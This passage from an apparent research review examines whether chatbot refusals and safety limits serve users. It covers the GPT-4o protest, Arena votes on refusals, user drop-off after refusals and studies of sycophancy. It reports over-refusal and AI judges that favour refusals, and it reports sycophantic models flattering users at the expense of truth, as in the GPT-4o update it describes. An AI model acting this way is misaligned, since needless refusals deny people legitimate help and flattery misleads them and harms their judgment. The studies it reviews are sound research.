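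The 0.1 per cent figure is a good reason to doubt that most users wanted GPT-4o back, but it understates the demand among people who could choose it. When GPT-5 launched, only paying subscribers could choose models from a menu. If the figure counts everybody who uses ChatGPT, the share among subscribers must have been higher. Those who chose GPT-4o also had to put up with routing, which may have driven some away. ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer, so 0.1 per cent could be hundreds of thousands of people.

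Users had 15 days to prepare. After the August protest, Platformer had argued that companies should give users at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI moved partway towards this in May 2026, when it gave 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice to users of o3, another older model.

The protesters' main argument was that the newer models did not replace what they were losing. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and had an AI model sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its responses, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative. Posts could give two reasons, so these percentages overlap. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February,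 months after the routing began.

Others saw the attachment as the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief at losing an attachment rather than "a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal, which would make the attachment a safety concern. This worry is serious for someone who relies on GPT-4o for comfort, but it can also be used to dismiss any complaint from a person who liked the model, including a novelist who simply thought it wrote better dialogue.

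In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. OpenAI's retirement notice doesn't give safety as a reason. Based on the reasons it does give, the retirement was an ordinary business decision. If OpenAI also wanted to separate people from a model it thought was bad for them, the retirement was partly paternalistic, and the company didn't disclose that motive.

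The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, eight months after the model's removal, according to a Chinese article, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI was then about to withdraw the oldest version of GPT-4o that developers could use. One campaigner now wanted OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it themselves. The campaigner wasn't asking for the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe.

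### Three grievances

The protesters objected to losing a product, to OpenAI overriding their choice without telling them, and to being protected against their will. Many had more than one of these complaints, but only the last is about paternalism.

Users can be upset at losing a chatbot even when the company is not trying to protect them. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, whose flagship version had arrived in ChatGPT only that July. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans mourned the model and thought its replacement inferior, and that one called the change "painful". Their complaint closely resembles the one about GPT-4o, although replacing GPT-5.6 was a routine upgrade. Longer notice, continued access to old models or a release of the weights would each help these users without requiring looser safety limits.

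Users' complaint about being overridden without notice is about honesty, and it would be just as strong if OpenAI had switched models to save money, as some users suspected in August. OpenAI had announced the routing in a blog post, but ChatGPT did not tell people when it was rerouting them. Seven weeks after Altman had promised to show which model was answering, users still had to ask. Luka's users had a similar grievance, since their companions changed overnight without explanation. OpenAI could largely resolve this complaint by visibly labeling each rerouted reply, without giving up the routing.

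A label would not satisfy a subscriber who knows that ChatGPT switches models when they are upset, has used GPT-4o for a year, and would rather take the risk. They have a real complaint about paternalism, because OpenAI's safety routing restricts their choice for their own benefit and they cannot decline it. OpenAI could meet this objection only by letting them turn the routing off or by applying it more narrowly.

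Wu's data give a rough idea of how much of the protest was about this. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 per cent called for access to GPT-4o. Interference with the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing and safety mechanisms, was opposed in 21 per cent, and 20 per cent called for more control over which model users got. Posts could fall into more than one category.

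Even among people who opposed interference, only 15 per cent of posts appealed to users' rights or the legitimacy of OpenAI's decision. More posts mentioned the lack of an adequate alternative (39 per cent) or the model's style or quality (30 per cent).

These percentages are approximate. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, not of demands, against a human reader, using a sample of 200 posts. The categories also do not separate anger at secrecy from anger at protection. But the protest was loudest over the August removal and the February retirement, when people were losing GPT-4o altogether, so much of it would probably have happened even without a safety limit.

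## Do users prefer less restricted models, and do they leave when refused?

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o were unusually attached to it, so their protest is a poor guide to what most users want. Better evidence comes from votes between answers from unnamed chatbots, logs of what people did after a refusal, and the number of people who use less restricted chatbots. Users strongly prefer an answer to a refusal, and some end the conversation when refused. There is much less evidence that people choose a chatbot because it has fewer limits.

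### Votes between anonymous answers

On the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), two models respond to a user's request, and the user can vote for the better response or declare a tie. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) explains that voting is voluntary. It adds that Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a user's opinion of OpenAI or Google is unlikely to affect it.

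Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used these votes to measure how users react to refusals. Pasch kept 49,938 of the 57,477 comparisons, those in which the user had made only one request. This excluded longer conversations, in which a user might have argued with a refusal or tried to get around it.

To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. The model's labels matched the hand labels for 88 per cent of a test set it had not been trained on. Pasch counted a refusal as ethical if the chatbot cited a concern such as safety or legality, or clearly declined for such a reason, and as technical if the chatbot lacked the information or ability to help. For example, "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" was an ethical refusal when the user had asked how to hack a computer. It was a technical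 refusal when a user asked for the current gold price and the chatbot said it had no live data. Pasch counted responses that gave both kinds of reason as ethical.

Pasch used separate labels for disclaimers, responses in which the model raises a concern but still attempts the task. For example, one model said it did not encourage gambling, then gave the user the betting formula they wanted.

| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
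|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ordinary answers won only 36 per cent of the time because 31 per cent of their comparisons were ties and because they were usually paired with other ordinary answers. The 8 per cent win rate for ethical refusals should therefore be compared with 36 per cent rather than 50. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4 per cent of the time. After adjusting for model strength, response length and how closely each response matched the request, Pasch still found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

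People who ask for something naturally prefer the response that provides it, so these votes are weaker evidence of resentment than they look. Technical refusals also leave the user without an answer, but they did better than ethical refusals, winning 13 per cent of the time against ordinary answers. This may be because users find moral refusals insulting, but it may also be because some technical refusals compete with invented answers, which ethical refusals seldom do. For example, a model that quotes a gold price without live data has probably made it up, and an honest refusal is the better response.

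Responses that gave an answer but added an ethical disclaimer won 27 per cent of the time against ordinary answers, far more often than ethical refusals did. On Arena, at least, users seem to mind a missing answer much more than a moral comment. Longer ethical refusals also did better than short ones, although experiments such as *Let Them Down Easy!* test the effect of wording more directly.

Users were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when their requests were potentially harmful. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool did not flag 70 per cent of them, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged requests won 7 per cent of the time and lost 55 per cent. Refusals of flagged requests won 11 per cent and lost 43 per cent, and where the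 request was flagged as seeking help with illegal activity, they won 15 per cent and lost 34 per cent.

Part of this tolerance may only be apparent, because if a request is bad enough, the other model will often refuse too, and a refusal can then win or tie. About half of the comparisons over illegal activity were ties. Pasch's breakdown by type of request does not separate cases in which both models refused from those in which only one did, so users' attitudes may change less than the results suggest.

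Refusals of violent requests won only 5 per cent of the time, which would support novelists' complaints about losing their fight scenes. However, Pasch reports identical rates of wins, losses and ties for sexual requests. That is odd for groups of 234 and 42 requests, so the figures for individual categories may be unreliable.

Arena's users are also volunteers, and many probably came to test the models. They can vote for the more permissive answer without paying for it or facing the consequences of how anyone uses it. Their votes show what they wanted at that moment, which may not have been good for them.

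### Refusals and competition between models

If users dislike refusals this much, a strict company might lose them to a more permissive competitor. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, investigated this by applying a discrete choice model to Arena votes. Economists use these models to estimate how much people value each feature of the options they choose between, assuming that each person picks the option worth most to them. In Kireyev and Vitorino's model, users decide whether to make a safe or a risky request, and which AI model will give them the best response, allowing for the chance of a refusal.

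Refusals can help a weaker competitor. Suppose a writer would value a violent scene from the best model at 10 and one from a weaker model at 6. If the best model refuses half the time and the weaker one never does, the best model's average value to the writer is only 5, so the weaker one is the better choice. For requests that neither model refuses, the best model is still much better.

Kireyev and Vitorino found this pattern in the votes. Proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares, but they also refused more often than open-source models. Their strictness let lower-quality open-source models compete for risky requests, which made the market less concentrated. If a regulator forced every model to follow the same rules, the open-source models would lose this advantage and the proprietary ones could become more dominant. The regulator would therefore have to weigh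 safety against competition.

These market shares are modelled from votes, and real customers' choices also depend on price, habit and whether their employer pays. But strictness varies enough for switching to make sense, since a biologist refused by one company can often get an answer from another. *RefusalBench* put the same biology research prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's developer service as through other providers.

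### What people do after a refusal

People who vote against a refusal may still keep using the chatbot that gave it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used records of real conversations to measure how often a refusal makes people stop.

Simply comparing conversations with and without refusals overstates how much refusals drive users away, because people who make risky requests often leave after one message whatever the chatbot says. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the difference shrank to 3 points once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked for.

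A company could get a better answer by refusing requests at random, but it would then have to answer some risky requests it would normally refuse. Kireyev instead used the randomness already present in chatbots. They choose their words partly by chance, so the same model can refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on another. This creates a natural experiment, in which chance sorts people into refused and answered groups much as an experimenter would.

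In one set of logs, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for an episode based on the film *Encanto* in which Mirabel hypnotises her cousin Dolores into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once, so the content of the request cannot explain which users got a refusal.

Kireyev started with 354,127 English conversations with 15 models, from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He used an AI model to classify whether each first response was a refusal, and recorded whether the user sent another message. Software converted each opening request into 1,024 numbers, so that requests with similar meanings have similar numbers. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the requests for risk, and Kireyev analysed only those with at least a slight sign of it, since harmless requests are seldom refused.

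Few requests appear ten times word for word, so Kireyev matched nearly identical requests and trained statistical models for all the others. The models used a request's content and risk to predict how likely the chatbot was to refuse it and how likely the user was to continue after a refusal or an answer.

The quantity that Kireyev wanted to estimate is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

T = 1 means that the chatbot refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user continues after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. E stands for the average. For conversations in which the chatbot refused, the formula measures how much less often users continued than they would have if it had answered. Nobody can observe what a refused user would have done after an answer, so Kireyev estimated it from similar requests that the chatbot did answer.

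One of the nine refused *Encanto* users left without another message. The statistical model predicted a 29 per cent chance that this user would have continued after an answer, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 0.29. The user who got the episode also left, despite a predicted 37 per cent chance of continuing. Kireyev uses such errors to correct the estimate, because if people who get answers leave more often than predicted, refusals are responsible for less of the shortfall than it first seemed. After these corrections, refusals by this version of GPT-4 Turbo lowered the chance of continuing by an average of 13.4 percentage points.

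Kireyev studied 19 combinations of model and conversation set, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. Some WildChat models appear twice because Kireyev took one sample from general traffic and another from risky requests alone.

| Model | Conversations | Change in users continuing (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
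| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
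| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 pairs, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small effect, while the interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo is so wide that refusals could have led many users to leave or many to continue.

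The drops are large in relative terms, because many people stop after one message even when they get an answer. Kireyev's figures imply that about 10 per cent of the refused GPT-4o users in the risky sample would have continued after an answer, while about 7 per cent continued after a refusal. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the share fell from about 31 to 21 per cent. Across the seven pairs, refusals cut the number of people who continued by a quarter to a half.

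The GPT-4o results also suggest that the effect depends on who is using the model. The same version lost 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in the risky sample. The intervals overlap, so some of that gap could be chance, but a company would be unwise to apply an estimate from someone else's users to its own.

### Users who stay are often trying again

Users who send another message after a refusal may still want what they asked for. Kireyev had an AI model classify 3,046 such messages. Of the non-blank messages, 58 per cent repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20 per cent tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. After an ordinary answer, only 6.5 per cent of follow-up messages used such tactics. Complaints were also about eight times as common after refusals.

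This measure can be misleading, as it was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model whose users seemed keener to continue after a refusal. In its logs, 41 per cent of the messages that followed a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused to write. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the apparent increase fell from 8.2 to 1.9 points and could easily have been zero. A few persistent users probably account for most of the increase.

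Kireyev concludes that the measured drops understate how much refusals reduce satisfied use, since many users who stayed were still trying to overcome the refusal. That is reasonable, but the logs also don't show why other users left. They may have gone to another chatbot, looked the answer up, or given up on a bad idea, in which case the limit worked.

### How far the logs apply to today's chatbots

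The conversations took place between April 2023 and July 2025, with models well behind those people use now. The estimated effect gets smaller across successive versions of GPT-4, and the newest model, GPT-4.1 mini, showed almost no effect. These results don't establish that refusals have become less off-putting, because the intervals for the GPT-4 versions overlap and the GPT-4.1 mini data came from only about a thousand people, a minority of whom accounted for nearly all the conversations.

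Both collections come from free websites popular with enthusiasts and testers. Consumer apps may also apply different limits to the same model. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested sensitive statements on companies' chat websites and developer APIs, and found that moderation differed systematically between the two.

The method also assumes that chance decides which of two similar requests the model refuses. If refusals also depend on something the meaning and risk scores miss, such as a trick that experienced users have learned, refused users may differ from the others in ways that also affect whether they continue. In six of the 13 pairs, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but the results for other pairs are less secure. When Kireyev used a different AI judge to identify refusals, the larger effects remained,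 but the drop for Vicuna-13b was no longer significant.

This method works poorly for some of the strictest models, whose users have most reason to complain. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of risky requests, so predictably that it answered too few similar ones to allow a comparison. Kireyev left it out of the 13 models, along with two early Claude models that had too few refusals in the data.

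More importantly, Kireyev measured whether people sent one more message, not whether they cancelled an account or came back the next day. Kireyev cites an earlier study of a banking chatbot, which found that a single failure to make progress preceded about 45 per cent of cases in which people gave up on it for good. That finding may not apply to refusals, because a general-purpose chatbot that refuses to write a violent story can still fix a spreadsheet, while a banking chatbot that cannot understand a customer cannot help them at all.

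Refusals are also uncommon in ordinary use. In the general sample of 14,848 GPT-4o conversations, the model refused 540 opening requests with some sign of risk. A drop of 7.6 percentage points among these means that refusals ended about 41 conversations early, or roughly three in every thousand. Most users would rarely have reason to leave over refusals, though a novelist who meets them every day may well do so.

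### Do people choose less restricted chatbots?

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the best-known chatbot that its makers have promoted as less restricted. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's features at the end of March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier. We would expect growth like this if many people wanted fewer limits.

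But Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, so people can use it without looking for a new chatbot. Social Media Today puts X's audience at about 550 million, and Grok's users amount to only around 21 per cent of that audience. Someone who asks Grok to explain a post on X has not chosen it over ChatGPT because of its policy on erotica.

Payment is better evidence of preference, and Grok does badly on that measure. Fortune (2026) calculates that 1.6 per cent of Grok's users, or 1.9 million people, paid for a subscription, compared with roughly 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users in 2025. Only 3 per cent of businesses in one set of adoption data paid for xAI's products. Businesses have little use for a chatbot that will swear, so their choices are better evidence about quality and reliability than about limits.

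By December 2026, Grok's growth had largely stalled, while Gemini and Claude were gaining quickly on ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). ChatGPT has reached a billion weekly users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Companies count users differently, so these figures support only rough comparisons. Still, Claude grew even though Anthropic's service often refused the biology prompts, which counts against the view that users mainly want fewer refusals. Most people never ask Claude about biology research, and they may tolerate its strictness there because it is good at something else.

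A newer paid product, Grok Bot, has done better. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, reports that it had 800,000 paying users a week by November 2026, but also that Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue. Much of Grok Bot's growth may come from customers getting a lot of computing for their money, so it is weak evidence of demand for fewer limits.

The appeal of fewer limits is just as hard to isolate with other less restricted services. Venice.ai advertises private as well as uncensored AI, and some of its customers may care mainly about who can read their conversations. It also sells access to ordinary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so even a subscriber may not be using a less restricted model. People who run a model on their own computer may also do so for privacy, or to avoid a monthly bill. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models*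 (2026) counted 3,471 original models that had their safeguards removed and were shared publicly between January 2024 and March 2026. This count measures supply, and many of those models may have hardly any users.

People who pay for a romantic companion chatbot want roleplay that a general assistant may refuse, but they may have no objection to limits on answers about weapons or medicine. Counting them as supporters of less restricted AI in general would exaggerate how many people want it.

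A company could separate these motives by offering the same model at the same price, with and without a particular limit, and seeing which version people kept using. Luka came closest to this test, unintentionally, when it removed erotic roleplay from Replika. Posts about refunds surged and Luka partly reversed the change, which suggests that people may leave when a new limit takes away the main thing they were paying for. Fewer of a general assistant's users depend on any one thing it might refuse, so it would probably lose a smaller share of its customers over a similar limit.

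## Do users' preferences show what is good for them?

Arena's voters much prefer an answer to a refusal. This shows that a chatbot that refused less would serve them better only if people can tell, when they judge a response, whether it will do them good. Sometimes they can. A novelist who reads two versions of a fight scene is the best judge of which one is usable. But somebody who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not be able to tell a correct answer from a dangerous one, and will probably be pleased with either.

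### False answers please people more than refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to true answers, false answers and refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each of 599 participants in the United States read a chatbot's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had prepared a true and a false answer to every question, and participants saw either one of these or a refusal. One group got nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. In two other groups, each participant got two refusals, and in the remaining two, each got four. The chatbot gave a brief reason for refusing in one of the two-refusal groups and one of the four-refusal groups.

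Participants rated their satisfaction with each response on a five-point scale. Answers, whether true or false, scored about 1.9 points higher on average than refusals, while true answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. Whether participants got an answer therefore affected their satisfaction more than twice as much as whether the answer was correct.

Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, so they were not simply fooled. But the averages imply an accuracy rating of about 3.1 out of 5 for the false answers, so participants were unsure about them and did not knowingly prefer falsehoods.

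Giving a reason for refusals made people more satisfied with them when refusals were rare. Satisfaction with refusals rose from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that received two, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 in the groups that received four could easily be due to chance. Even with reasons, people who received two refusals were slightly less satisfied across all 18 responses (3.21) than people whose chatbot never refused and was wrong half the time (3.38).

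When the chatbot refused, it said that it was unable to answer, and the only reasons it gave were too little information or conflicting information. None of these refusals were about safety, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about limits. People may react differently when a chatbot knows the answer and withholds it. The experiment is better evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of what is good for users. People liked false answers more than admissions of ignorance, even though a false answer about health can injure someone and an admission of ignorance usually just leads them to look elsewhere.

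### Training a model on approval

Developers often ask people which of two responses is better and train the model to produce more responses like the ones they choose. Nahar and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. A user asks what the capital of Pennsylvania was in 1850. One response is State College, which is false, and the other is a statement that the model isn't confident enough to answer. If the user picks State College because it is at least an answer, the training rewards guessing.

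OpenAI had a similar problem with flattery in April 2025. It trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. That month it released an update to GPT-4o meant to make the model's personality more intuitive, but withdrew it the following week because the model had become sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

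The ratings probably recorded real preferences. Someone can enjoy one compliment and still dislike a chatbot that praises everything they write. But users also helped to correct the mistake, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. Some people evidently see the danger. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5 per cent of the user discussions it examined, including worries that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts and bad decisions. The episode is stronger evidence against trusting people's first reactions than against trusting their judgment after they have used something for a while.

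### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half the chatbots affirmed what the user had done, about as often as commercial models do, and the others did not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming chatbot were about one point surer that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 covered three experiments and 2,405 people.

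Nobody knows who was right in those 800 conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have had good reason. An earlier experiment by the same researchers partly answers this objection. It used written disputes in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and affirming responses still made participants who imagined themselves as the narrator feel more justified.

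The effects can also build up slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal topics with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after the conversations than those with a neutral one. By the end, however, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot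 more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

A user who cannot see a harm cannot take it into account when rating a response. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on unfamiliar technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and the great majority could not tell the chatbots apart. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting or tone.

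Other experiments are less alarming. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of a chatbot to put accuracy ahead of agreement and compared it with the ordinary version and two sycophantic ones. In automated tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the most sycophantic 9 per cent. When 200 people discussed public policy with the chatbots, the accurate version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. But when another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails, the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The instructions may also have changed the chatbot's warmth, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. If so, a developer could make an honest chatbot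 more popular without making it less honest.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the strongest counter-evidence. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then some consulted a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to move them further apart, as it would have done if it had simply reinforced their views. It also made people slightly more accurate in tasks that had a right answer. People seem to have discounted the flattery and used the information.

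Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a more candid chatbot, so their findings are compatible. A flattering chatbot can be better than none and still worse than a candid one. People may also find it easier to discount flattery about an investment than about a quarrel with their sister.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested an even more sycophantic version, which users found less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so they do not want unlimited flattery. Companies that follow users' preferences would not necessarily make chatbots ever more sycophantic, though they might have little reason to make them less so.

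Together, the experiments suggest that people's approval is least reliable when they cannot check an answer, or when it feels good now but harms them later. Neither condition applies to most of the fiction writers on OpenAI's forum, because they can see whether a scene works, and a bland scene will be no more useful to them later. Their preference for fewer refusals is therefore good evidence of what would serve them. A lonely user's preference for a chatbot that always takes their side is weaker evidence, as is a patient's preference for a confident answer about a dose.

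### AI judges like refusals more than people do

If people's approval is an unreliable signal, developers could instead use AI judges, which are models that compare other models' responses. Many already do, because AI judges are cheaper and faster than human raters. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested whether AI judges treat refusals as people do. Pasch had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons he had used to study human votes.

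The table shows how refusals on ethical grounds fared. The last column compares them with ordinary answers, after adjusting for features such as length.

| Judge | Won | Lost | Tied | Fall in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 51% | 41% | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 23 |

The disagreement is smaller than the win rates suggest. Refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with people, but they lost about equally often. Much of the difference arises because people declared ties far more often, for every kind of response. When both models refuse, a person may call it a tie, while an AI judge picks the better-worded refusal. The adjusted figures, which are a fairer comparison, still show that GPT-4o penalised ethical refusals much less than people did, but Llama 3 70B was closer to the human voters.

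The AI judges were lenient towards ethical refusals but not technical ones, where the model lacked the information or ability to help. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as people did, and Llama 3 70B penalised them more. Both judges marked technical refusals down more than ethical ones, while people did the opposite. Pasch suggests that developers have trained these models to prioritise safety, so they rate the same caution highly in other models. That is plausible, but he did not examine their training. Newer judges may behave differently, since developers have worked to reduce unnecessary refusals.

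A model that learns from human votes will tend to refuse too little, and may also learn to guess and flatter. One that learns from AI judges like these may refuse more than users want. If it is then used as a judge, the next model could learn the same tendency, even though no one decided that chatbots should be stricter. Pasch takes no position on whether human votes or AI judgments are the right guide. He points out that refusals may serve a legitimate purpose even when users dislike them, for example when a chatbot talks to children. He recommends that developers check AI judgments against those of human raters and publish any bias they find.

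Neither signal measures whether the user was better off. To find that out, a developer would have to follow people for longer, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and look at what happened in their lives as well as how they rated the chatbot.

### A mistaken preference does not settle who decides

Even if some users want something that is bad for them, it does not follow that a company may withhold it. Most people think adults are entitled to make many poor choices about food, money and partners. Showing that a choice is unwise is not enough to justify overriding it.

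The experiments on flattery also support candour much more directly than refusal. Cheng and colleagues found that people did better with a chatbot that was willing to disagree, but this gives no reason to think they would do better with one that declined to talk. A user who is told they were unfair to their sister can ignore the criticism, but if the chatbot refuses to discuss the quarrel, they get neither flattery nor honest advice.

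Companies also have weak grounds for claiming to know what is good for users. Cheng and colleagues note that flattery encourages people to come back, so developers have little incentive to curb it. A company may therefore indulge its customers' mistakes when that is profitable and correct them when it fears a lawsuit. This is a reason to ask for evidence that a protective limit helps the people it restricts, though it does not make every such limit wrong.

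### What the public wants

A company might instead defend its limits by arguing that most people want them. Opinion polls give this some support, especially for limits on minors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, polled more than 2,000 registered voters about chatbots designed to form romantic or erotic relationships. Sixty-one per cent called it unacceptable for companies to offer them, and 82 per cent agreed that the law should keep the chatbots from under-16s. People can find a product unacceptable without wanting to ban it, so support for restricting adults may be lower than 61 per cent.

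People are close to unanimous in opposing sexualised chatbots for minors. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans want AI safeguards by a 9 to 1 margin* reports that more than 89 per cent of every age group opposed letting companies engage minors with such chatbots, including 92 per cent of adults under 35. Ninety per cent thought families should be able to sue if a company's AI contributed to harm such as a child's suicide. Many adults would also accept some inconvenience to themselves. In a Common Sense Media survey that Vilcarino (2026) describes, more than half wanted age verification for AI services and chatbots, which adults would have to complete too.

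Support for limits depends on the particular limit, even when it applies only to minors. Change Research's *Voters Back Some Digital Blue Laws for Minors but Not Others* (2026) found that voters overwhelmingly wanted to keep minors away from online pornography but were much less keen to lock teenagers out of Instagram at 11pm. That poll was not about chatbots, but it suggests that support for one rule should not be taken as support for protection in general. A parent who wants to ban erotic chatbots for children may see no reason for a chatbot to refuse an adult a fasting plan.

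The people in these polls are very different from the protesters and Arena's voters. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, so many of those polled have probably never had a chatbot refuse a request. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) finds that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Most people who disapprove of romantic chatbots would therefore lose nothing if companies withdrew them, while the users who mourned their Replika companions lost something they cared about. The polls represent the public better, but the protesters know more about what people lose when a limit affects them.

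A majority also cannot consent on behalf of the minority who use a product. Even if 61 per cent of voters disapprove of romantic chatbots, a limit on them restricts adults who want one and have not consented to it. Some of the majority may disapprove on moral grounds rather than out of concern for the user. The polls are more useful on limits that protect other people, since those people have a stake in the rule even if they never use a chatbot.

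### Wanting limits and resenting refusals

Polls and votes can conflict even when the same people take part in both. People asked about limits in general will probably think of a child or a would-be bomb-maker. When a chatbot refuses their own request, they know they meant no harm. They also experience all the drawbacks of the refusal and see none of its benefits, because nobody can point to the injury that a limit prevented.

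The experiment by Nahar and colleagues shows how these attitudes can coexist. Participants strongly disliked individual refusals, but at the end they rated the chatbot as a whole about equally whether it had refused none, two or four of their questions. The ratings covered qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. The main exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who preferred the chatbot that never refused. Refusals might also lower the ratings of people who meet them daily, such as a novelist who uses the chatbot for work.

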